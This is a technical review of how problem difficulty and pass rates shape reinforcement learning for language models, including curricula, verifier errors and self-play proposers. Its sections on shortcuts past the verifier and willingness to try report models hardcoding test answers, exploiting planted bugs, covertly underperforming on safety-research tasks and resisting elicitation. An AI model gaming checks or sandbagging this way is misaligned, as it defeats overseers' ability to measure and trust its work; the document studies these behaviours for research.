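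After Prakash and Buvanesh added an equal number of easier problems, with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the hard problems without any change to the training algorithm. Two other types of easy problem did not help, and the model learned the easy half of the data but failed the hard half. It learned to explore only two branches before answering when the easy problems had two branches of five nodes. When they had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. Prakash and Buvanesh then mixed the hard problems and all three easy types in equal parts, and the model learned all four, so a trainer may not need to know in advance which easy problems will transfer.

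Qu, Setlur and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in mathematics. They selected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. The same model later passed 0.57% of its attempts at these problems, so at least some were solvable. Training only on 256 of them raised the pass rate to 13.6%, but adding easier problems reduced the gain. Qu, Setlur and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, a tendency for the model to keep improving on problems where it already earns reward, at the expense of problems where it does not.

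Their method, POPE, gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution. For each hard problem, they find the shortest prefix that lets the untrained model succeed at least once, then train on equal numbers of problems with and without the prefix. The model never learns to imitate the prefix itself, only to continue from it. The table shows how often a single attempt at the hard problems succeeded after training, with no prefix at test time:

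| Training problems | Without prefixes | With POPE |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| 256 hard and 256 easier | 8.2% | 14.3% |
| 256 hard and 1,000 easier | 2.2% | 14.0% |

POPE helped most when easier problems dominated the mixture. Dilution may account for some of the damage in the middle column, because hard problems make up only a fifth of the largest mixture. The model solved about the same share of hard problems at least once in 16 attempts with either mixture (24% and 25%), so the extra easy problems seem mainly to have slowed progress on problems it could sometimes solve. But dilution can't explain all of the damage, because in an experiment with just two problems, an unrelated easy problem slowed progress on the hard one much more than a closely related easy problem did.

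Relatedness may also explain the disagreement with Prakash and Buvanesh. Finding a path through a small graph takes the same procedure as finding one through a large graph, whereas two mathematics problems may share very little. The spacing of difficulties could matter too, since the mathematics mixtures combined problems with pass rates near zero and problems with pass rates of about 30% or more, with little in between. Adding 1,000 of the easier problems did raise accuracy on AIME 2025 from 49.6% to 61.9%, even though it held back progress on the hard set.

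Newer methods adjust the amount of help to the current pass rate. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints for problems where every rollout in a group fails. That model receives the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution. The solver then makes a new group of attempts with each of several hints, and the best group replaces the failed one. The hint writer's reward also depends on how well success with the hint is expected to transfer to the problem without it, which discourages hints that simply reveal the answer.

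*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) steers the pass rate toward a target by giving the model part of the solution. After each batch, the trainer lengthens these solution prefixes if too few rollouts succeeded and shortens them if too many did. Harder problems get longer prefixes, and all prefixes shrink to nothing by the end of training. The attempts are also shorter, so a 1.7-billion-parameter model could go through the data about 2.1 times with the computation that ordinary GRPO needed to go through it once. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) replays the beginnings of recorded attempts to move both hard and easy groups toward a pass rate of one half. It reports speedups of 2.01 times for a 14-billion-parameter model and 1.55 times for a 32-billion-parameter model. All these methods change the problem the model faces, so a pass rate near one half no longer means that the model would succeed half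 the time without help.

### How entropy collapse empties the useful band

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. It usually falls during training, on other prompts as well as on the training problems. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found lower entropy even on prompts outside mathematics, though the drop was larger on mathematical ones.

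This loss of variety pushes pass rates toward 0 or 1. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem with probability 0.3 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. Training on other problems shifts probability toward the model's most likely answer, roughly as if each probability were raised to a power and the results rescaled to add up to 1. With a power of 3, the correct answer falls to 0.17 and the more common wrong answer rises to 0.78. If the most common answer had been the correct one, the same change would have raised the pass rate from 0.5 to 0.78. In both cases the pass rate moves away from the middle, where groups give the strongest updates.

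*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) measured how much final answers varied across 256 responses per question from two small models. After training, the answers varied less at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the original models almost never solved. On the harder questions, the trained models often converged on wrong answers, which made even an occasional success less likely.

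A model can also start reinforcement learning with too little variety in its attempts. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes models that had trained too long on worked solutions beforehand. Their attempts at a problem were nearly identical and nearly always wrong, so most groups gave no update, and the models had little chance of recovering. At a pass rate of 0.02, for instance, 85% of groups of eight contain no correct attempt and so give no update.

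The share of silent groups is a poor measure of this kind of collapse because it also rises in healthy training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in a GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, it rose toward 100% simply because the problems were being solved. A trainer has to count all-right and all-wrong groups separately to tell success from collapse.

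Rewarding the model for higher entropy can slow the loss, but it is risky when most problems are hard. In the POPE experiments, an entropy bonus made the model's outputs increasingly random without making more of the hard problems solvable.

### When pass rates rise and then collapse

In the growth model, a pass rate never falls as long as the verifier is sound. Real pass rates do fall, partly because of interference and entropy collapse. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) proves that overly large steps can also make learning collapse, even if every update points in the right direction.

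In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems with REINFORCE, an older and simpler method than GRPO. In one 200-step run, the pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by the end, even though the problems and the verifier's marking had not changed. Lin interprets this to mean that training first strengthened useful behavior and then narrowed the model onto brittle patterns that had earned reward. This resembles entropy collapse, but Lin had not yet measured how varied the attempts were.

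REINFORCE, as Lin used it, does not subtract the group's mean reward, so when all the rollouts in a group pass, it makes every one of them more probable. GRPO would not update the model in that case. Training with this version of REINFORCE could therefore keep narrowing the model's outputs on problems it had already mastered.

This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO did not prevent the drops either. Lin ran chains of ten 20-step runs, each starting from the end of the previous one. Within a run, the pass rate ended on average 17.6 points below its peak with REINFORCE and 16.5 points below with GRPO. But GRPO preserved more from one run to the next. After ten runs, the pass rate averaged 20.7% with GRPO and 11.8% with REINFORCE over five seeds. In a separate test with REINFORCE, a penalty for moving away from a reference model did not prevent the collapses.

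Noise probably accounts for some of these drops, because the highest of 20 noisy measurements will usually exceed the last one even if nothing has changed. When Lin restarted training from the supposedly collapsed model at step 150, the first measurement was 41%, though it fell to zero within 20 steps. Models trained with REINFORCE for five runs scored 12.3% on one set of held-out Python problems and 41.5% on another. The results are good evidence that pass rates can fall sharply on unchanged problems, but the near-total collapse after 200 steps comes from a single seed.

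### Bringing back dropped problems

A difficulty filter can stop the training loop from correcting itself. If the trainer permanently drops a problem once the model has mastered it, nothing pushes the pass rate back up if the model later forgets how to solve it. Problems permanently dropped as too hard also stay out of training, even if the model later becomes able to learn from them.

The remedy is to readmit dropped problems occasionally. AdaCuRL, a 2025 curriculum method, revisits earlier data to limit forgetting. Such checks can take little compute because serious forgetting is easy to detect. If a mastered problem's pass rate has fallen to 0.7, a group of eight attempts will include at least one failure 94% of the time. Attempting each mastered problem once in every ten passes would take a tenth of the compute of keeping it in training, but it would catch small declines less reliably.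 At a pass rate of 0.95, a group of eight includes a failure only 34% of the time.

How often a trainer should recheck pass rates depends on how much the model forgets, which probably varies between runs. In the GSM8K run that Li and colleagues tracked, the pass rates of individual problems rose and fell, though some of that movement was probably sampling noise. Their model also kept training on the whole dataset, so it could relearn problems it had started to forget. A run that drops mastered problems might forget more.

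### Steering by change instead of level

Another approach is to choose problems by learning progress, or how quickly the pass rate is changing. In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017), Matiisen and others favored tasks on which the learner's score was changing fastest in either direction, so a task came back when the learner began to forget it. In *Mastering Rate Based Curriculum Learning* (2020), Willems and others argued that this method used training examples inefficiently. They got better results by favoring tasks that the learner had not yet mastered but whose easier prerequisites it had mastered.

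In the growth model, the current pass rate already determines how fast it will change, so measuring learning progress adds no information. Learning progress becomes informative when the pass rate doesn't predict improvement. For example, if a model passes half of its attempts at a problem by guessing and never improves, the problem's learnability, p(1 − p), is at its maximum, but its learning progress is zero. Stranded and mastered problems also show no learning progress, so this signal can't distinguish between them or help the model solve the stranded ones.

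Learning progress is also much harder to measure. At p = 0.5, the difference between two estimates from eight rollouts each has a standard error of 0.25. A plausible gain between two visits is 0.05, and reducing the standard error to that size would take 200 rollouts per visit. The method is therefore better suited to broad categories of problems, where the trainer can average over many attempts.

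The self-evolving curriculum (SEC), a 2025 method for language models, selects among such categories with a bandit algorithm, which balances choosing the most promising category against testing the others. Its signal is the average absolute size of the advantages, although Prakash and Buvanesh describe it as the model's learning progress. Under GRPO, this average is 2σ for each group, so it depends on the current pass rate, not on how that rate has changed.

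## Does the pass rate track how hard a problem really is?

A trainer can use pass rates without knowing whether they match any other measure of difficulty. A problem that the current model solves half the time gives strong updates, whatever makes it hard. Whether pass rates match other measures matters for broader claims, such as saying that a run has moved on to harder problems. It also matters for deciding what to do about a low pass rate, since more training won't fix a wrong reference answer.

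"Real" difficulty could mean how often people solve a problem, how often other models solve it, or how many steps a solution needs. Pass rates usually agree with these measures only moderately, and the agreement varies a lot between datasets.

### How often people solve it

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, gave eight models 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave exam questions to 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, and fitted the simplest form of item response theory to the results. The table shows how well difficulty for models matched difficulty for people, as a rank correlation:

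| Questions | Difficulty for models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| E2H-AMC, 500 problems | Error rate of eight models | 0.535 |
| HARP, 500 problems | Error rate of eight models | 0.354 |
| SAT Math, 1,385 questions | Fitted difficulty, 21 models | 0.386 |
| USMLE (US medical licensing), 667 questions | Fitted difficulty, 21 models | 0.134 |

*RIDE* (2025) found a relation of similar strength in mathematics, with a correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings and language models' average accuracy.

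The medical questions were too easy for the models to rank well. Over 90% of the models correctly answered 75.6% of the questions, so those questions were hard to tell apart by difficulty. Even among the third that medical students found hardest, 70.4% were this easy for the models. On SAT Math, the shares were 54.6% overall and 32.2% among the hardest third, so the questions that were hard for people were also less often trivial for models.

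Models and people differ mostly on problems that people find hard and models solve. Li, Chen and colleagues found that most models failed at most 1.3% of the questions that people found easy, in any of their four exams. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test on Dutch word puzzles, shows the same pattern in a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments were wrong. Some of those items may not be very hard for people in general, because three people will all miss an item one time in eight even if half of people can solve it.

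Single answers also understate how well difficulty for models agrees with difficulty for people. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) used questions from PANCE, the US exam for physician assistants. Difficulty for people had a correlation of at most 0.269 with whether a model answered correctly, and up to 0.386 with the probability a model gave to the correct option. That probability is close to a pass rate, so a pass rate over many rollouts should match human difficulty better than one answer does.

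The most extreme results come from small samples. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.866 between the pass rates of AI systems and students on programming exam problems, but its significance values suggest that it compared only about eight problems. The AI pass rate was much higher than the students' on several of the harder problems, so even in this study, AI pass rates matched the order of difficulty for students better than the students' actual pass rates.

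*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranked 18 Vietnamese school exams by average mark and found that the rankings from three open models had correlations of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.35 with the human ranking. The paper rejects sample size as an explanation, but a sample of 18 exams would usually be too small to detect a true correlation of 0.3. Ranking whole exams is also weak evidence of whether models and people find the same problems hard within each exam.

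In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict problem difficulty from the internal activations of 60 models. The best probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with human-derived difficulty on E2H-AMC, but only 0.58 with difficulty derived from other models' results on GSM8K. During a reinforcement learning run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe for human-derived difficulty became more accurate, while the probe for model-derived difficulty became less accurate.

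Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that difficulty estimates based on model performance become misaligned as models improve. Their experiment is weak evidence against measuring difficulty by a model's own pass rate, because the GSM8K labels came from a fixed collection of other models. The GSM8K and AMC datasets also differ in content as well as in the source of their labels. GSM8K contains only grade-school problems, and the model was trained on MATH, which is closer to the AMC problems.

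### How often other models solve it

Models agree with each other better than with people, although single answers hide much of the agreement. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the correctness of individual answers had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.52 between pairs of models. Averaging over several models removes much of the noise. If single answers from any two models have a correlation of r, the averages of two separate groups of n models should have a correlation of

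nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.40 and n = 8, the reliability is 0.84. If the eight models that Bao and colleagues used agree with each other about this well, a second set of eight would rank the problems in much the same order. The correlations with human difficulty, 0.354 and 0.535, are far lower, so the small number of models probably explains little of the gap.

Item response theory estimates this shared order when the test-takers are models. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) collected public leaderboard results for between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each of six datasets. They fitted the formula given earlier, with an ability a for each model and a difficulty b for each question, then sorted each dataset's questions into ten equal bins by b. The accuracy of newer Qwen3 models, which were not used in the fit, fell steadily from the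 easiest bin to the hardest.

In this simple form of the theory, if every model attempts every question, ordering the questions by b is the same as ordering them by how many models solved them. The formula becomes useful when models attempt different questions, because it can distinguish low pass rates caused by hard questions from those caused by weak models. It can also put problems from different stages of a training run on one scale. Bae and colleagues tested selected batches on a fixed checkpoint for a similar purpose.

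The formula also assumes that the order of problems by difficulty never changes, because it gives each model a single ability. Real models are better at some kinds of problems than others, and even the language of a problem can change the order. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated difficulties separately for translated versions of the same questions. The average correlation between the difficulties in two languages was 0.50 for grade-school mathematics and 0.52 for MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Translation errors and noisy estimates probably account for part of the disagreement.

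Small changes in presentation may also affect the pass rate. Bao and colleagues describe a competition problem that Qwen3-8B solved in its original form, although three quarters of the reference models failed it. They then gave Qwen3-8B seven versions with the same mathematics, including a dialogue, a table of answer options and a Chinese translation. It got two right, gave the same wrong answer to three and produced no readable answer to two. A model with a pass rate near 0.3 could get similar results from seven attempts at the original wording, so this example doesn't show whether the failures were due to the changes or to chance.

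This kind of inconsistency is itself a sign of difficulty. Across problems, its correlation with the other models' error rate was 0.53 to 0.56. Solution length did about as well, at 0.49 to 0.57, and the correlation with length also held among problems that the tested model had answered correctly (0.48 on HARP and 0.59 on E2H-AMC). Solution length may therefore help distinguish the difficulty of two problems that both have a pass rate of 1.

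### How many steps it takes

The number of steps in a solution seems the most objective measure, since it involves no test-takers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, define the complexity κ of a problem as the smallest number of elementary steps in any valid solution. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability, the pass rate should fall exponentially:

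p = e^(−λκ)

where λ depends on the model. For example, a 95% success rate per step gives a pass rate of 0.60 for 10 steps and 0.08 for 50. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the pass rates become 0.90 and 0.61. The number of steps stays the same throughout.

Zhang and colleagues note that κ is generally impossible to compute in practice, because doing so would require searching all possible solutions. Researchers therefore count the steps in a reference solution or build problems with a known structure.

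The results for GSM8K fit the exponential formula well. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports accuracy of 91.2% on problems with one or two calculation steps and 66.7% on problems with seven or more, averaged over three small models. With a success rate of 94% per step, the formula would give an accuracy of 91% for an average of 1.5 steps and 65% for seven.

Averages over many problems hide large differences between them. Kordi and colleagues found that the number of steps in a solution had a correlation of 0.49 with the fitted difficulty for models in GSM8K, but −0.08 in MATH. The leaderboard tested only the hardest of MATH's five levels, which probably weakened the correlation there. Written solutions also skip different amounts of work, so their length is a poor estimate of κ.

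Even in purpose-built problems, fewer steps do not always mean a higher pass rate. Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 a summation question, a squaring question, and a question that combined the two. Its accuracy was 12.5% lower on the squaring question alone than on the combination. They also built a benchmark in which each problem has 30 versions that repeat the same operation more and more times, and for most models accuracy generally fell as the repetitions increased. But when they joined two unrelated problems into one, the results did not match what their proposed laws predict from the results on each problem alone.

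The answer also depends on what is counted as a measure of difficulty. *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) found that accuracy on logic problems fell as a measure of logical complexity rose, even among problems with about the same number of premises.

Pass rates stop tracking a problem's structural difficulty once the problem is far beyond the model. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if a formal grammar, a set of rules for building strings of symbols, could produce a given string. The work for standard algorithms grows with the number of rules times the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length multiplies the work by eight. On the larger grammars, all the models fell to near-chance accuracy. They also tended to write shorter reasoning as the task grew and to guess instead of applying an algorithm.

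*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found a similar collapse on puzzles, where accuracy dropped to almost zero beyond a level of complexity that differed between models. Past that level, a problem has the same pass rate as one ten times as complex. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's score fell from 83.8% on the easiest level to 5.7% on the hardest, while three other models fell to 1% or less. Two of those three solved none of the hardest problems, so their pass rates can't be used to rank those problems, though GPT-5's can still rank some of them.

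### When the verifier makes mistakes

A pass rate can also misrepresent the model it measures. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the same training problems. In mathematics, with 16 rollouts per problem, the smaller model always solved 32.4% of the problems and the larger model always solved 42.0%. The share never solved was nearly the same, at 21.4% for the smaller model and 20.7% for the larger. In code, the share never solved fell from 28% for the smaller model to 17.1% for the larger.

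Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the unsolved mathematics problems, because if it did, the larger model should have solved noticeably more of them. Some probably have wrong reference answers, which a correct answer won't match however capable the model is. Many of the others may have been too hard for both models.

Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. If p is the chance that an attempt is really correct, the measured pass rate is

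0.90p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.85p

An impossible problem then has a measured pass rate of 0.05, and a fully mastered one has 0.90. Errors of this size have little effect in the middle but a large one at the ends:

| True rate of correct answers | Measured pass rate | Mixed groups of eight | Mixed groups with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 34% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 54% | 34% |
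| 0.50 | 0.475 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 71% | 34% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 57% | 0% |

DAPO's dynamic sampling keeps every mixed group, so it would keep a mastered problem more than half the time. Late in a run, mastered problems could fill much of the batch. If 60% of the pool is mastered, 20% is impossible and 20% has a true rate of 0.5, two thirds of the mixed groups will come from problems the model has already mastered or cannot learn to solve.

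Larger groups make this worse. With 16 rollouts, the impossible problem gives a mixed group 56% of the time and the mastered one 81%. A narrower difficulty filter helps. With groups of eight, a filter that keeps pass rates from 0.2 to 0.8 accepts the impossible problem 6% of the time and the mastered one 19%.

The effect on training depends on whether the verifier's errors are random. If they are, the accepted attempts at an impossible problem are no better than the rejected ones, so the updates cancel on average, though they still add noise. On the mastered problem, 38% of groups contain exactly one rejection, and GRPO gives the rejected answer, though correct, an advantage of −2.65. For problems between these two extremes, random errors multiply Dr. GRPO's average update by 0.85 without changing its direction.

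Systematic errors are more serious because they push training in the wrong direction. Suppose a reference answer is wrong, and the model gives the right answer 80% of the time and the reference answer 20%. The measured pass rate is 0.20, so the problem looks hard but within reach. As training raises the pass rate, the model gets worse at the problem.

### Lucky guesses and length limits

Guessing raises the pass rate even when the verifier works perfectly. If a guess succeeds with probability c whenever the model can't solve a problem, a model that truly solves it with probability p has a measured pass rate of

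c + (1 − c)p

Guessing adds c(1 − p) to the pass rate, where c is the chance of guessing correctly and p is the chance of solving the problem without guessing. The addition is largest when p is low. If a model cannot solve a four-option question at all, its measured pass rate is still 0.25, and 90% of groups of eight attempts contain both right and wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question the measured rate is 0.5, where learnability is highest. A filter that favors middle pass rates would therefore strongly favor problems from RELIC's largest grammars if the model guessed at random on them. Multiple-choice science data, such as DRIFT used, carries the same risk. A fuller version of item response theory includes c as a third parameter to estimate guessing separately from difficulty.

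Length limits lower the pass rate, as Lu and colleagues found with gpt-oss-120b. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so a tight limit lowers their pass rates most and exaggerates the gap between them and easy problems.

### Not knowing and not being able

A model may also fail because it lacks a fact that it could not work out by reasoning. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built 15 professional tasks around such facts. Each task has a short document of private conventions, and the instructions are the same whether or not the model receives it. In one task, the model must calculate a product's cost from its parts. The document sets a 12% overhead that compounds at every level and a price of zero for parts with no listed price. Without the document, a capable model could choose other reasonable rules and fail.

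Claude Opus 4.8, working as an agent that could read and write files, passed 51 of 75 attempts with the documents (68.0%) and none without them. On the costing task, Tian and colleagues also tried a document with plausible but wrong conventions. The model failed all five attempts with it, but succeeded five times with the correct document. They designed the tasks to produce a zero without the documents, but the result still shows that a model can have a pass rate of zero on work it is able to do.

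A second model, Qwen3.6-Plus, passed 22.7% of its attempts with the documents. Tian and colleagues took two tasks on which it had failed all five attempts and put the document and the data into a single conversation, with no files or tools. They asked the model to restate the conventions and then solve the task, and it succeeded in all ten conversations for each task. The model had the knowledge and could do the calculation, so the failures probably came from finding files, using tools or formatting the output.

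Missing information matters on ordinary benchmarks too. Tian and colleagues calculated from published results that GPT-4.1, when given a procedural manual, solved 53% of the telecom support tasks it had failed in every trial without one. Each task had only four trials, so the model would probably have solved some of these without the manual if it had tried again.

These cases need different remedies. Easier problems may help a model that can't yet carry out a calculation, but it can't learn a private overhead rate from them. For that, the trainer should either provide the document or drop the problem.

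### Shortcuts past the verifier

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended task, for example by writing a program that returns stored answers to known tests. If an attempt that would otherwise fail gets through this way with probability h, the measured pass rate is

p + (1 − p)h

With p = 0.05 and h = 0.4, the pass rate is 0.43, so a problem that the model almost never solves honestly looks like one of medium difficulty.

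The distortion is worse if h rises with difficulty, and there is evidence that it does. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five models three games (Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle) at five levels of difficulty. They planted a hidden solution file and a bug in the game's code, so that a program could detect when a model used either. The rate of hacking rose with difficulty for most models and games. Each rate comes from only ten plays and is uncertain by up to 16 percentage points, but the trend recurs across models and games. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it.

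Models also take shortcuts more often on flawed problems. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems along with files containing many of the tests. In nine of the problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions, and on some of these nine an honest solution had almost no chance of passing. Each agent hardcoded test answers on two to four of the nine (22.2% to 44.4%), compared with 0% to 2.1% of the other 145. The difference is large, though nine problems are too few for a precise rate.

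A hack changes the pass rate only if the verifier accepts it. Gabor and colleagues kept some tests hidden from the agents, and no hardcoded solution to the 145 clear problems passed all the hidden tests. But Claude Code wrote programs that handled only common cases for 20.7% of those problems, and three of these programs passed every test, including the hidden ones. During training, GRPO would reinforce any such program, and the pass rate could rise until the problem looked mastered.

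### Willingness to try

A pass rate measures what a model does, which may be less than what it can do. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. OpenAI found that the gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and that the model did not disclose that its work was worse. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to underperform can resist reinforcement learning intended to bring out their abilities.

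## How is a model rewarded for writing problems of the right difficulty?

Usually, a solver attempts each new problem several times, and the model that wrote the problem, called the proposer, is rewarded if some attempts pass and others fail. Proposers trained this way can write harder problems as training goes on. But when researchers removed the difficulty reward or stopped training the proposer, the solver kept most of its improvement.

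### The loop in Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model in both roles, without any problems written by people. The prompt tells the model which role to play. Every problem is built from a short Python program, an input, and the output that the program returns. The three task types differ in what the solver has to work out:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
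- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that produces that output.
- In induction, it sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program.

Suppose the program reverses a list and keeps every other item, so that [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] becomes [5, 3, 1]. In the abduction task, [1, 9, 3, 9, 5] is also correct, because it produces the same output. For induction, the trainer holds back half of the pairs and tests the solver's program on them too.

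Each training step runs as follows:

1. The proposer reads six earlier problems and writes a new program and input that differ from them. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program twice. The trainer rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden module or gives two different outputs. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the problem's reference answer.
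3. The solver attempts the problem eight times, and Python checks the answers. The share that pass is s, the same estimate as p-hat.
4. The proposer earns 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1. An invalid proposal earns −1.
5. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one.
6. The trainer updates the model's weights with the rewards from both roles.

The proposer receives a reward of 0.75 if two of the eight attempts pass and 0.125 if seven pass. The process started from one program, which returns its input unchanged.

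The reward affects which problems the proposer writes later, but every valid problem enters the store of examples, even if its reward was zero. The trainer compares each reward with others in the batch from the same role and task type, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same problem. A problem that the solver always gets right can therefore still change the model, even though the proposer gets no reward for it.

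### Results and successors

The best 7-billion-parameter model in the 2025 experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder. Training raised its average score from 56.6% to 61.6% on three coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, although the training problems were all about programs. Its combined average of 50.4% was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model of the same size, which was trained on 57,000 human-selected problems.

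That comparison favors Absolute Zero, because the earlier model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. When Absolute Zero started from the same version, it reached 46.8%, against 48.6% for Open-Reasoner-Zero. That was still notable for a method that used no human-written problems. Absolute Zero's gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

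Zhao and colleagues also tested a version that trained only the solver and merely prompted the model to write problems. It averaged 45.4%, compared with 46.8% for the full method and 39.8% before training, so it kept 5.6 of the 7.0 points gained. Training the solver still changed how the model wrote problems, because the two roles share weights. Removing the earlier problems from the proposer's prompt did more harm, lowering the average to 43.8%.

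Later researchers applied the loop to other kinds of problem. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) lists successors that write search questions whose answers come from retrieved documents, tasks that require calls to software tools, and entire simulated environments. One of these, SPADE, steers its proposer by how much a hint improves the solver's performance, instead of by the pass rate alone.

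### Self-play on real software

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to real code repositories instead of short programs. The proposer explores a repository, finds out how to run its tests, breaks some of the code, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. The solver receives the broken code and a description of the missing test requirements, and must repair the code so that the original tests pass.

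A series of checks confirms that a bug is real before the solver receives it. Enough tests must pass on the original code and fail on the broken code. To check that every changed file contributes to the failure, the trainer also restores the files one at a time and rejects the bug if restoring one of them leaves every failing test still failing.

The proposer's reward is

−1 if the bug fails these checks

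−0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1

1 − 1.8s otherwise

For valid bugs, self-play SWE-RL's reward equals Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8. The two rewards therefore rank valid problems in the same order, but they give validity different weight. In Absolute Zero, moving from an invalid problem to a valid one that the solver never solves adds 1 point, and moving from there to the best possible score adds 0.875. In self-play SWE-RL, the same two steps add 0.2 and 1.575, so difficulty accounts for far more of the reward.

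The 32-billion-parameter model improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It also stayed ahead of a model trained on human-written issues and tests from the same repositories. Training the model only to repair bugs collected from earlier self-play runs worked less well than having it also keep creating new ones.

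### Which problems each reward favors

The table compares these formulas with three others. The first is learnability, s(1 − s). The second is 1 − 2|s − 1/2|, the difficulty score in R-Zero (2025), which also uses the solver's answers to determine what is correct. The third is a band that gives a reward of 1 for one to three successes in eight attempts and 0 otherwise. The final column gives the true pass rate at which a problem receives the highest average reward if the solver makes eight attempts.

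| Reward | s = 1/8 | s = 1/2 | s = 7/8 | Best true pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − s (Absolute Zero) | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.26 |
| 1 − 1.8s (self-play SWE-RL) | 0.775 | 0.1 | −0.575 | 0.26 |
| s(1 − s) | 0.109 | 0.25 | 0.109 | 0.50 |
| 1 − 2 × distance of s from 1/2 (R-Zero) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Band from 1/8 to 3/8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |

Absolute Zero's highest reward is for one success in eight, but a proposer that aims for a true pass rate of 1/8 will often get no successes and earn nothing. If the true pass rate is p, the average reward is

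(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

The first term is the average of 1 − s over all groups. The second removes the groups with no successes, which would otherwise earn 1. The result is largest at p = 1 − 8^(−1/7), or about 0.26. Wei and colleagues make the same argument for their own formula and put its peak at around 0.2.

The pass rate that earns the most reward depends on the number of attempts per problem. It falls to 0.17 with 16 attempts and 0.06 with 64, because more attempts make at least one success on a very hard problem more likely. Using more attempts to measure difficulty more accurately would also push the proposer toward harder problems, unless the trainer changed the reward formula.

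The two symmetric formulas favor problems that the solver gets right half the time, where GRPO's updates are largest. The reward falls more sharply away from the middle under R-Zero's formula, where one success in eight earns 25% of the maximum, than under s(1 − s), where it earns 44%. Like 1 − s, the band favors hard problems, but it rewards one success and three successes equally. If a proposer's problems are all too easy, they also all earn the same reward, so the proposer gets no signal to write slightly harder ones.

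Favoring hard problems only slightly weakens the training signal at first for a solver that trains with GRPO. At a pass rate of 0.26, the large-group multiplier is still 87% of its maximum, and about 9% of groups of eight attempts give no learning signal because every attempt gets the same reward. Hard problems may also stay useful for longer, since the solver has more room to improve on them. But none of these formulas depends on what the problem is about, so a proposer can score well with problems from which the solver learns little.

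### Does the difficulty reward help?

Wei and colleagues compared their formula with a reward of 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, regardless of the solver's pass rate. The results were nearly the same. Wei and colleagues suggest this is because a single number is noisy and gives the proposer little information about what made a bug hard.

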